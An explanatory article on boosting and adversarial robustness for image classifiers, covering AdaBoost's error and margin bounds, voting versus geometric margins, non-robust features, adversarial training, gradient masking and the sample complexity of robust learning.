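# Boosting, robust classifiers and adversarial examples

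## Adversarial examples, robust error and how boosting works

Boosting is a machine learning method that combines many inaccurate classifiers into one accurate one. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Boosting trains simple classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the inputs that the previous classifier mislabeled, and then combines their predictions by vote. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives two standard cases: noise too faint for people to notice that fools image-recognition systems, and small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars.

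Boosting and the study of adversarial examples developed separately. Boosting dates from around 1990 and aims at accuracy on ordinary data, while most of the work on adversarial examples came after 2013, as deep neural networks spread. Boosting is relevant to robustness because it is a general method for turning a small advantage into a large one, and the usual ways of training a classifier tend to produce only a little robustness. Whether the method works for robustness depends on how error is defined.

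### Clean error and robust error

Suppose that inputs x arrive from some unknown distribution, each with a true label y that is either +1 or −1. The clean error of a classifier h is its ordinary error rate:

clean error of h = P[ h(x) ≠ y ]

To bring in an adversary, attach to every input x a perturbation set U(x), the set of changed versions of x that the adversary may present in its place. The standard choice is a ball of fixed radius ε in the maximum norm, which limits the largest change to any single coordinate:

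U(x) = { z : |zⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j }

The robust error of h is then the probability that h goes wrong somewhere in that set:

robust error of h = P[ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]

The robust error equals the clean error if U(x) contains only x. When U(x) is a ball around x, the robust error is at least as high as the clean error, because the adversary can choose x itself.

Under the maximum norm, an adversary can shift every pixel of an image at once, each by up to ε in either direction. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ε = 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Such a small change can matter because an image has many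 coordinates, 3,072 in the case of CIFAR-10. For example, a linear classifier might take the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight of size 0.01. Moving one number by 8/255 changes the sum by about 0.0003, but moving all of them, each in its harmful direction, changes it by about 0.96.

A classifier can have zero clean error but nonzero robust error, as a one-dimensional example shows. Four inputs lie on a line, at 0.2 and 0.45 (both labeled −1) and at 0.7 and 0.9 (both labeled +1). A classifier that predicts +1 for values of at least 0.5 has zero clean error on these inputs. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move 0.45 up to 0.55, where it is misclassified, but can move 0.7 down only to 0.6, so the robust error is one in four. Raising the threshold to 0.58 keeps the clean error at zero and reduces the robust error to zero.

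### Training for the worst case

Adversarial training fits a model to perturbed examples that an attack finds during training. Andriushchenko and Hein, who called it the most popular defence, state the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max{ L( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) : |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j }

θ stands for the parameters of the model f, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. Training alternates between the two levels. For each example, an attack algorithm searches for a δ that makes the loss large, and then an ordinary training step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

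The inner maximisation is the hard part because finding the worst perturbation for a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. An attack therefore returns a damaging δ, but not necessarily the most damaging one. This affects measurement as well as training, because the failures that an attack finds give only a lower bound on the robust error. A better attack might find more, and Andriushchenko and Hein point to many neural-network defences that stronger attacks later broke. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no point in U(x) changes the classifier's answer on x.

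Theorists usually study a cleaner procedure, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Given a sample of m training examples and a class H of candidate classifiers, RERM chooses a member of H with the lowest robust error on the sample:

choose h in H to minimise (1/m) Σᵢ max{ 1[ h(z) ≠ yᵢ ] : z in U(xᵢ) }

The symbol 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. RERM is an idealised form of adversarial training, with a perfect attack, a perfect optimiser, and a loss that counts mistakes directly. On the four points above, it would place the cut between 0.55 and 0.6, whereas ordinary training could equally place it at 0.5. Negative results about RERM are informative because they cannot result from a weak attack or a badly tuned optimiser.

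### AdaBoost, round by round

Boosting began with Kearns and Valiant's theoretical question of whether a learning algorithm that does slightly better than guessing can always be turned into one that is as accurate as desired. Schapire (2013) recounts in *Advances in Boosting* that he developed the first provable polynomial-time boosting algorithm in 1989, that Freund found a much more efficient one a year later, and that the two of them introduced AdaBoost in 1995, which removed many of the practical difficulties of the earlier algorithms.

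Boosting starts with a weak learner, a learning procedure that returns classifiers whose error is at least a fixed amount γ, called the edge, below one half on every reweighting of the data. With an edge of 0.1, each classifier is right on at least 60% of the data by weight, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The usual textbook weak learner returns decision stumps, which classify by comparing a single coordinate with a threshold.

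AdaBoost keeps a weight Dₜ(i) on each of the m training examples and works as follows.

1. Give every example the same weight, D₁(i) = 1/m.
2. In round t, pass the weighted data to the weak learner and receive a classifier hₜ. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong; the total is its weighted error, errₜ.
3. Give hₜ a vote of size αₜ = ½ ln( (1 − errₜ) / errₜ ). The vote is zero at an error of one half and grows as the error falls.
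4. Multiply the weight of each example that hₜ got wrong by exp(αₜ) and the weight of every other example by exp(−αₜ). Rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1, and return to step 2.
5. After T rounds, answer each new input x with the sign of f(x) = Σₜ αₜhₜ(x), which is a weighted majority vote.

A weak learner that cannot handle weights can train instead on a random sample in which heavier examples turn up more often.

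In their lecture slides *Ensembles II*, Ren and MacKay (2019) work through three rounds on ten points. The first stump misclassifies three of the ten, so its error is 0.30 and its vote 0.42. Step 4 then raises the weight of each misclassified point from 1/10 to 1/6 and lowers each of the other seven to 1/14, so the three misclassified points carry exactly half of the total weight. In every round, the classifier just chosen does no better than chance on the new weights, so the weak learner has to choose a different one. The second stump has an error of 0.21 and a vote of 0.66, and the third an error of 0.14 and a vote of 0.91. The weights imply that each of these errors comes from three points that the earlier stumps classified correctly. At most one stump therefore misclassifies any given point, and since any two of the votes outweigh the third, the combined classifier gets all ten points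 right.

In boosting, each classifier depends on all the earlier ones. Bagging, the other common way of building a voting classifier, trains its classifiers independently on random subsamples, so it can train them all in parallel.

### How fast the training error falls

The guarantee behind AdaBoost is a bound on the fraction of training examples that the final vote gets wrong. Schapire gives the argument in a few lines. If the vote is wrong on example i, then yᵢf(xᵢ) is zero or negative, so exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) is at least 1. The training error is therefore at most the average of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the sample. Unrolling the reweighting rule shows that this average equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T, where Zₜ is the number by which step 4 divides the weights in round t to make them add up to 1. For a classifier with weighted error errₜ,

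Zₜ = (1 − errₜ) exp(−αₜ) + errₜ exp(αₜ)

The vote in step 3 is the value of αₜ that makes Zₜ smallest, and with it Zₜ = 2√( errₜ(1 − errₜ) ). Writing errₜ = ½ − γₜ turns this into √(1 − 4γₜ²), which is at most exp(−2γₜ²). If every round has an edge of at least γ, multiplying the rounds together gives

training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T)

With γ = 0.1 the bound is exp(−0.02T), which drops below 1% at T = 231, when 0.02T first exceeds ln 100 ≈ 4.605. Because the bound depends on the square of the edge, halving the edge to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed, to 922, and doubling it to 0.2 reduces the number to 58. On a sample of 1,000 examples, an error below 1/1,000 must be zero, so an edge of 0.1 guarantees no errors on the sample within 346 rounds.

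These are worst-case figures, and the error is often lower in practice. On the ten points above, the product of the three Zₜ bounds the error at about 0.52, but the actual error is already zero.

The bound applies to error on the training sample, but users care about error on new data. Adding classifiers makes the vote a more complicated rule, which can overfit the training sample but often does not. On a standard letter-recognition dataset, Ren and MacKay show boosted decision trees that reach zero training error by round 5, while their test error keeps falling, from 8.4% at round 5 to 3.3% after 100 rounds and 3.1% after 1,000. The usual explanation is that further rounds widen the voting margin, which is the weighted share of correct votes minus the weighted share of wrong ones.

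### α-Boost, the version with a fixed step

Much of the theory on robust classifiers uses α-Boost, a simpler variant of AdaBoost. It uses the same step size α in every round, regardless of the weighted error of hₜ, and gives every classifier an equal vote at the end.

When the edge γ is known, a natural step size is α = ½ ln( (1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ) ), the value used in an AdaBoost variant from *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019). AdaBoost itself would give this vote to a classifier with an error of exactly ½ − γ; for γ = 0.1 it is about 0.20. The argument above still gives the bound exp(−2γ²T), because a classifier with an edge larger than γ only makes Zₜ smaller. However, α-Boost is not adaptive. It needs to know γ in advance, and it gives no extra vote to a classifier that turns out to be very accurate.

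In return, its output is an unweighted majority vote, which is easier to reason about. Montasser runs α-Boost with classifiers whose weighted error is below 1/3 and continues until at least 5/9 of them are right on every training point. Because 5/9 is more than half, he can then discard most of the classifiers without losing the majority. This margin requires extra rounds. With errors of at most 1/3, a step of 1/8 and 1,000 training points, the same chain of inequalities guarantees a correct majority on every point after about 200 rounds, and a 5/9 majority after about 335.

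The step of 1/8 comes from *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022), which also applies boosting to robust error. The loop is the one already described, except that an example counts as a mistake if hₜ is wrong anywhere in U(x). The number of rounds grows as the logarithm of m. In this version the weak learner may fail with probability up to 1/3, so the algorithm measures each candidate's robust error on the weighted sample and calls the learner again until that error is 1/3 or less. The hard part is finding a weak learner that meets this stricter condition.

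### Measuring a class and stating a guarantee

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich its class H is. The VC dimension, d, measures this richness as the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. Single cuts on a line, with +1 to the right of the cut, have d = 1 because they can give one point either label but cannot label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Half-planes in the plane have d = 3. In non-adversarial learning, a class is learnable exactly when d is finite, and choosing the member with the fewest mistakes on the sample is then enough to learn it.

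The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of classifiers and points. It is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. For half-planes, d* = 2, because two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern, while three lines cut it into at most seven, too few for the eight patterns of three classifiers. In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Montasser notes that d* is exponentially larger than d for some classes, but equal or comparable to d for linear classifiers and some neural networks. Robust learning theory uses the dual dimension because an infinite perturbation set is hard to handle directly. Two perturbed points are interchangeable if each relevant classifier gives both the same label, and d* limits how many different points remain.

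A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a vote over members of H. If H is the class of half-planes, a learner that returns a majority vote over three half-planes is improper, since the region where the vote is +1 is usually not a half-plane. AdaBoost with stumps is improper in the same way. In ordinary learning, the distinction barely affects what is learnable, because proper learning suffices.

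Guarantees also depend on the lowest robust error the class can achieve. The setting is realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust error, and agnostic if we don't assume that one does. For the four points from before, the cut at 0.58 has zero robust error at ε = 0.1, so the problem is realizable for cuts on a line. At ε = 0.15 the adversary can move 0.45 up to 0.6 and 0.7 down to 0.55, so every cut fails on at least one of the four points, even though some cut still classifies all the clean points correctly. Enlarging the perturbation set can therefore turn a realizable problem into an agnostic one without any change in the data.

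In the realizable setting, a robust learner must, with high probability, achieve robust error below any chosen tolerance from a sample whose size does not depend on the distribution. In the agnostic setting, it must come within that tolerance of the best robust error in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size that suffices.

### Two meanings of "robust boosting"

The phrase "robust boosting" is older than the interest in adversarial examples, and much of the literature uses it in a different sense. Andriushchenko and Hein note that earlier work used it for boosting with large voting margins, or for boosting that tolerates outliers in the training data. Outliers and wrong labels are a problem for AdaBoost because the weight of an example is proportional to exp(−yf(x)). When an example has the wrong label, the vote keeps disagreeing with that label, and the example's weight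 can grow until it dominates the weak learner's training.

Two papers illustrate the older sense of robustness, which concerns problems in the training data. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) proposes Robustboost, which descends from algorithms that, late in a run, reduce the weight of examples on which the vote is badly wrong. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) replaces AdaBoost's loss with a tunable one, the α-loss, which is unrelated to α-Boost. It proves guarantees for the resulting algorithm on a construction by Long and Servedio (2008) in which wrong labels cause boosting methods like AdaBoost to fail. In the newer sense, robustness concerns inputs that an adversary alters at test time, even if the training data is flawless, so a classifier can be robust in either sense without being robust in the other.

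## Why accurate boosted classifiers still have adversarial examples

A boosted classifier can label every training example correctly, by a wide majority of votes, and still change its answer when an adversary shifts the input slightly. This can happen because AdaBoost tends to increase the voting margin, which measures how decisively the classifiers vote on an input, but doesn't take into account the geometric margin, which is how far the input must move before the answer changes.

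### How AdaBoost widens the voting margin

For an example x with label y, the voting margin is

voting margin = y Σₜ αₜhₜ(x) / Σₜ αₜ

The voting margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is correct. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) used it to explain why the test error of boosted trees on the letter-recognition data kept falling. After 5 rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

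Their main theorem relates these margins to error on new data. Suppose the base classifiers come from a class of VC dimension d and the sample has m examples. Then, with high probability and for every threshold s above zero,

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with voting margin at most s) + O( √( d log²(m/d) / (m s²) ) )

apart from a small term for the confidence level. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. To prove this, Schapire and colleagues replace the full vote with a vote among a small random sample of its members. When the margin is large, the sample almost always gives the same answer as the full vote, so a vote of 1,000 trees behaves like a much simpler rule.

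AdaBoost raises the margins for the same reason that it lowers the training error. If an example has a voting margin of at most s, then exp(−yf(x) + s Σₜ αₜ) is at least 1. Averaging over the sample, as in the earlier argument, gives

share of training examples with voting margin at most s ≤ ∏ₜ 2√( errₜ^(1−s) (1 − errₜ)^(1+s) )

Setting s = 0 gives the bound on the training error. If every classifier has an edge of at least γ, the share falls exponentially with the number of rounds for any s below γ. With γ = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the bound drops below 1% after 449 rounds, about twice the 231 rounds needed to bring the training error bound below 1%.

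Margin theory is only a rough guide to accuracy. Schapire and colleagues note that their bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, and that boosted stumps did not reach large margins in their experiments. Larger margins also do not always improve accuracy. *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* reports that Breiman's *arc-gv* algorithm produced uniformly higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case.

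### Why the geometric margin can stay small

AdaBoost uses only the labels that each classifier gives to the training points. These labels determine the weighted errors, the sizes of the votes and the new weights. Moving a stump's threshold between two neighbouring training values changes none of these labels, so every training point's voting margin stays the same.

The four inputs on a line from the previous section, at 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, show how weakly the two margins are related. Any cut between 0.45 and 0.7 separates the two labels, so a vote consisting of one stump with such a cut has a voting margin of 1, the highest possible, on all four inputs. A cut at 0.575 is 0.125 away from the nearest inputs, but with a cut at 0.46, the input at 0.45 has to move only 0.01 to change the answer. Placing every cut midway between its neighbouring inputs does not solve the problem, because on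 a feature with thousands of distinct values the neighbours are very close together.

The voting margin is a distance in the space of votes rather than the space of inputs. Schapire and colleagues describe each input x by its list of votes, (h₁(x), …, h_T(x)), and treat the ensemble as a linear classifier on these lists. The voting margin of a correctly classified example is then its distance, in the maximum norm, from the plane where the vote is tied. But an adversary changes x itself, and a tiny change in x can switch a vote from +1 to −1.

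Andriushchenko and Hein compared ordinary boosted stumps and boosted trees with versions they trained for robustness. Both classify every training point correctly, but the ordinary models have very small geometric margins and the robust models have large ones. The small margins were therefore not needed to fit the data.

### A vote of 100 stumps

Suppose a classifier has 100 stumps with equal votes, and each stump uses a different feature. If 70 stumps vote for the correct label on some input and 30 vote against it, the voting margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4.

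Under the maximum norm, the adversary can flip each stump independently, because no two stumps share a feature. Its best strategy is to flip every correct stump whose threshold is within reach and leave the 30 wrong stumps alone. If 21 of the 70 correct stumps are within reach, the vote becomes 49 correct to 51 wrong, and the classifier gets the input wrong. If only 20 are within reach, the vote is tied.

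Each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which lowers the margin by 0.02. If k correct stumps are within reach, the lowest margin that the adversary can produce is

0.4 − 0.02k

The adversary has to flip enough stumps to overcome the voting margin, and it can flip only those whose thresholds are close enough to the input. For example, if the distances between the input and the 70 thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, an adversary with ε = 0.15 can cross 30% of the thresholds, or 21.

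With 100 equally weighted stumps, a unanimous correct vote has a margin of 1, but it fails if an allowed perturbation can cross 51 of the thresholds. A correct vote of 51 to 49 is robust, despite its margin of only 0.02, if no allowed perturbation can cross the threshold of any of the 51 correct stumps.

### Many small changes that add up

In the example, no single change matters much, but together they reverse the answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this is the main reason why neural networks have adversarial examples. Consider a linear score w·x with n inputs, where the weights have average size a. The perturbation that moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

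ε · a · n

The effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays fixed. This formula gives the shift of 0.96 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. The shift is this large because the changes to the inputs all push the score the same way. If each input instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.017.

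Neural networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If the loss L is nearly linear around x, the most damaging perturbation is approximately

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error of a maxout network, a type of neural network with a clean error of about 1%, to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

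Goodfellow and colleagues also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined them to test whether a vote would help. An attack on the whole ensemble produced an error of 91.1%, and an attack designed for just one member still produced 87.9%. They explain that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so one perturbation harms them all.

The linearity account only partly explains why boosted stumps are vulnerable. Each stump uses one feature, so the score is a sum of one term per feature, and the stumps are vulnerable because harmful changes add up as they do in a linear score. However, each term is a step function. Its gradient is zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist, so the fast gradient sign method does not work and the adversary has to search the thresholds instead. Deeper trees combine several features, so their score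 no longer splits into separate terms for each feature.

For neural networks, the evidence on linearity is mixed. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its perturbed version lie on the same piece. They did not, and a path from the image crossed more pieces in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linearity account. That seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so networks could still be nearly linear. But the result does rule out the simplest version of the account, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images.

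*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so at least some adversarial examples come from the form of the network alone.

### Features that predict well but are easy to alter

The linearity account explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to signals that small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these signals are real patterns in the data that help with classification. It also objected to the linearity account, on the grounds that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

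They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the adversary has chosen the worst point in U(x):

useful: E[ y f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min{ y f(z) : z in U(x) } ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature has a clearly positive average correlation with the correct label on unmodified inputs, but a negative one when an adversary perturbs those inputs. Ordinary training depends only on the first correlation, so it uses both robust and non-robust features.

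These definitions apply directly to stumps. A stump that answers +1 and −1 equally often already has the right scale, so the two averages are 1 minus twice its clean error and 1 minus twice its robust error. Suppose a stump is right on 60% of the data, but the adversary can flip its answer on a quarter of those inputs, or 15% of the data. The first average, its usefulness, is then 0.2. The stump is robustly right on only 45% of the data, so the second average is −0.1. AdaBoost gives this stump the same vote as a perfectly stable stump with the same clean error.

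Voting can make the problem worse, because a majority vote pushes accuracy further from one half, whether the individual stumps are above or below it. Suppose that 100 such stumps read separate features, and that the stumps' mistakes and the features' distances from the thresholds are independent, which is an idealisation. The majority vote is right on about 97% of clean inputs but robustly right on only about 13%, compared with 45% for each stump. If the adversary could flip each stump on only 5% of the data, each stump would be robustly right on 55%, and the vote on about 82%.

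### The experiment with relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that all look mislabelled, to show that non-robust features carry real information. They started with an ordinary neural network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and used a 100-step attack to perturb the image until the network assigned it to that class. The perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so a dog still looked like a dog to a person. They then labelled the image with the target class, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

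In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they gave every image of a class the label of the next class in a fixed order. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes, with a maximum perturbation of 3. The percentages below are accuracies on the original test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
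| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second version is the stricter test because the visible features consistently match the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible shape of a dog would label every dog in the test set as the next class, and its accuracy would fall below 10%.

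A control experiment supports this interpretation. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to create the perturbations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-class labels. Small perturbations barely affect such a network, so the images perturbed using it contain little information about the new label.

They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that keeps only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25. On the original images, ordinary training gave 4.5% against the same attack and adversarial training gave 82.5%. Changing only the training data therefore made a large difference to robustness.

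### Objections and recent tests

In a published reply, Goh showed that visible features leak some information into the random-label images, enough to give a small amount of test accuracy. This objection does not apply to the next-class version, because leaked visible features would lower its accuracy.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) reproduced the random-label result on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks trained only on the perturbed, relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Leakage could account for part of this accuracy, because the study used only random labels.

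Mouton and colleagues also found that these features are useful only when the images resemble the training data. On PathMNIST, ordinary training scored 88.55% and adversarial training scored 76.08%. On the same images with blur, noise and other corruptions, ordinary training scored 24.89% and adversarial training scored 45.78%.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) cites another objection, a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only when a model learns from labels. This limits the account as a general theory of data, but the objection doesn't apply to AdaBoost, which always learns from labels.

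The most serious objection is that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points and compared the average output of these four before and after the perturbation. A large change suggests the perturbation altered a feature that all the networks use. If the output barely changes, they call the example an adversarial bug, a blind spot specific to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the examples were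 bugs when the perturbations were small, but most examples altered shared features when the perturbations were larger.

Crawford and colleagues checked the distinction by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the perturbed images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples built so that they would not fool other networks kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. They caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous scale, and that their measure assumes that separately trained networks learn similar decision boundaries.

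The same paper weakens the evidence from the filtered training set. In its reproduction, ordinary training on such a set gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The paper attributes the gap to non-robust features that remain in the filtered images.

The distinction between bugs and shared features matters for any voting classifier because independently trained members can outvote an error that only one of them makes, but not one that most of them share. The twelve networks that Goodfellow and colleagues combined mostly made shared errors, at least at the large perturbation of 0.25. All of these experiments used neural networks, so the argument for boosted stumps rests on how AdaBoost selects them. AdaBoost chooses each stump for how well its feature predicts the label on the reweighted training data, and this criterion does not exclude features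 that the adversary can easily alter.

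## Why training on perturbed examples can fail

Adversarial training can bring the loss on its perturbed training examples close to zero and still produce a classifier with high robust error. The attack may miss the most damaging perturbations, or the classifier may be robust on the training examples but not on new ones. For some classes of classifiers, a learner that must pick a single classifier from the class cannot reliably find a robust one, even with a perfect attack and any fixed amount of data.

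### When the attack misses the worst perturbation

The standard attack in adversarial training is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size η. It starts from a random perturbation δ within the allowed range and updates every coordinate j by

δⱼ ← δⱼ + η · sign(∂L/∂xⱼ), cut back to the range from −ε to ε

where the slope of the loss L is the slope at the current point x + δ. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, typically use ten steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Each step follows the local slope, so PGD can stop at a point where the loss is higher than nearby but lower than elsewhere in U(x). The model then trains on a perturbation weaker than one that a better attack would find.

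Training can make this problem worse because the model adapts to the attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes what happens when training uses a single gradient step. A flexible model can reach a low training loss by becoming robust, but it can also do so by bending its loss function until the linear approximation behind the attack no longer fits. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes the second outcome as an inequality, with x_adv for the example that the attack returns:

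L(x_adv) ≪ max{ L(z) : z in U(x) }

For example, suppose that ε = 0.1, the only input is at 0, and the score is positive when the answer is correct. The score is 1 at the input, rises slightly to the right, and then drops to −1 at 0.08. To the left, it falls slowly to 0.9 at −0.1. A one-step attack follows the slope at 0 and moves to −0.1, where the classifier is still right. The training loss at that point is low, even though the classifier is wrong at 0.08.

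*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also reports that single-step attacks on models trained this way produce examples that even undefended models classify easily. Training therefore weakened the attack itself, which is a different failure from memorising the attack's examples.

One remedy is to train with a multi-step attack, which takes more computation. Another is to generate some of the perturbed examples using other, already trained classifiers, since the model being trained cannot weaken an attack on a different model. Vivek and Babu (*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, 2020) instead add penalties to the single-step loss and report robustness comparable to that of multi-step training.

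### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are not useful for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design causes gradient masking and develops attacks for each cause.

Some defences clean or round the image before classifying it, using an operation with no useful gradient. The attack applies this operation as usual, but computes the gradient as if the operation left the image unchanged. This works because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. Other defences transform the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long loop of computations, which makes gradients extremely small or extremely large. For these defences,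 the attack rewrites the problem in variables that bypass the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven had an accuracy of 0% under attack, and two others had 5% and 9%. (These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the defences added.)

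Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two exceptions. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it does not mask gradients. This is good evidence that multi-step training produces some real robustness, although 47% is only an upper limit on the robust accuracy. They add that training against the maximum norm gives limited protection against other kinds of perturbation.

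Several test results suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited perturbation does not bring it to 100%.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so passing these tests does not rule it out.

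Boosted stumps are step functions, so they mask their gradients even when nobody intends it, and a plain gradient attack would make them look almost perfectly robust. Andriushchenko and Hein avoid this problem when training robust stumps and trees by computing or bounding the worst case directly.

### Robustness on the training set but not on new data

A classifier that resists strong attacks on its training examples may still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set under PGD attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy under attack on the training set. The same approach on MNIST gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with a small gap between training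 and test.

To explain why robustness might need more data, Schmidt and colleagues analyse a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate

The learner does not know the vector θ, which has n coordinates and length √n, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise σ can be as large as a small constant times n^(1/4), which is enough to hide the signal in any single coordinate when n is large.

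A single training example is still enough for a low clean error. The learner sets w = yx and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. The signal contributes θ·θ = n to the score, and the largest noise term is typically about σ²√n. With σ = c·n^(1/4), this noise is about c²n, so it is smaller than the signal if c is small.

The adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Since w contains the noise of the training example, a typical weight has a size of about σ, and the adversary can take roughly εσn away from a score of about n. This reverses the answer once ε is around 1/σ. Averaging yx over m examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√m, so the learner needs m to be of the order of ε²σ². With the largest permitted noise, that gives

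m ≥ C ε² √n

for some constant C, once ε is too large for one example to suffice. Suppose that n = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The classifier from one example then has a clean error well below 0.1%, but at ε = 0.25 its robust error is about one half. Averaging four examples brings the robust error well below 1%. The number needed grows with √n, so inputs with 100 times as many coordinates need about ten times as many examples.

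No other learning algorithm can do much better. Suppose θ is a random Gaussian vector. When there are few examples, every coordinate of the learner's best estimate of θ is smaller than ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract the estimate from inputs labelled +1 and add it to inputs labelled −1. Given what the learner knows, the two classes now look alike, so no classifier can separate them. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the expected robust error stays close to one half whenever m is below a constant times ε²√n / log n.

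How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the label slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. However, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, and it can learn from a single example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the amount of data networks needed to be robust on MNIST, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

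On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. This supports the explanation, but real images are not Gaussian, so the formula does not predict how many images a network needs.

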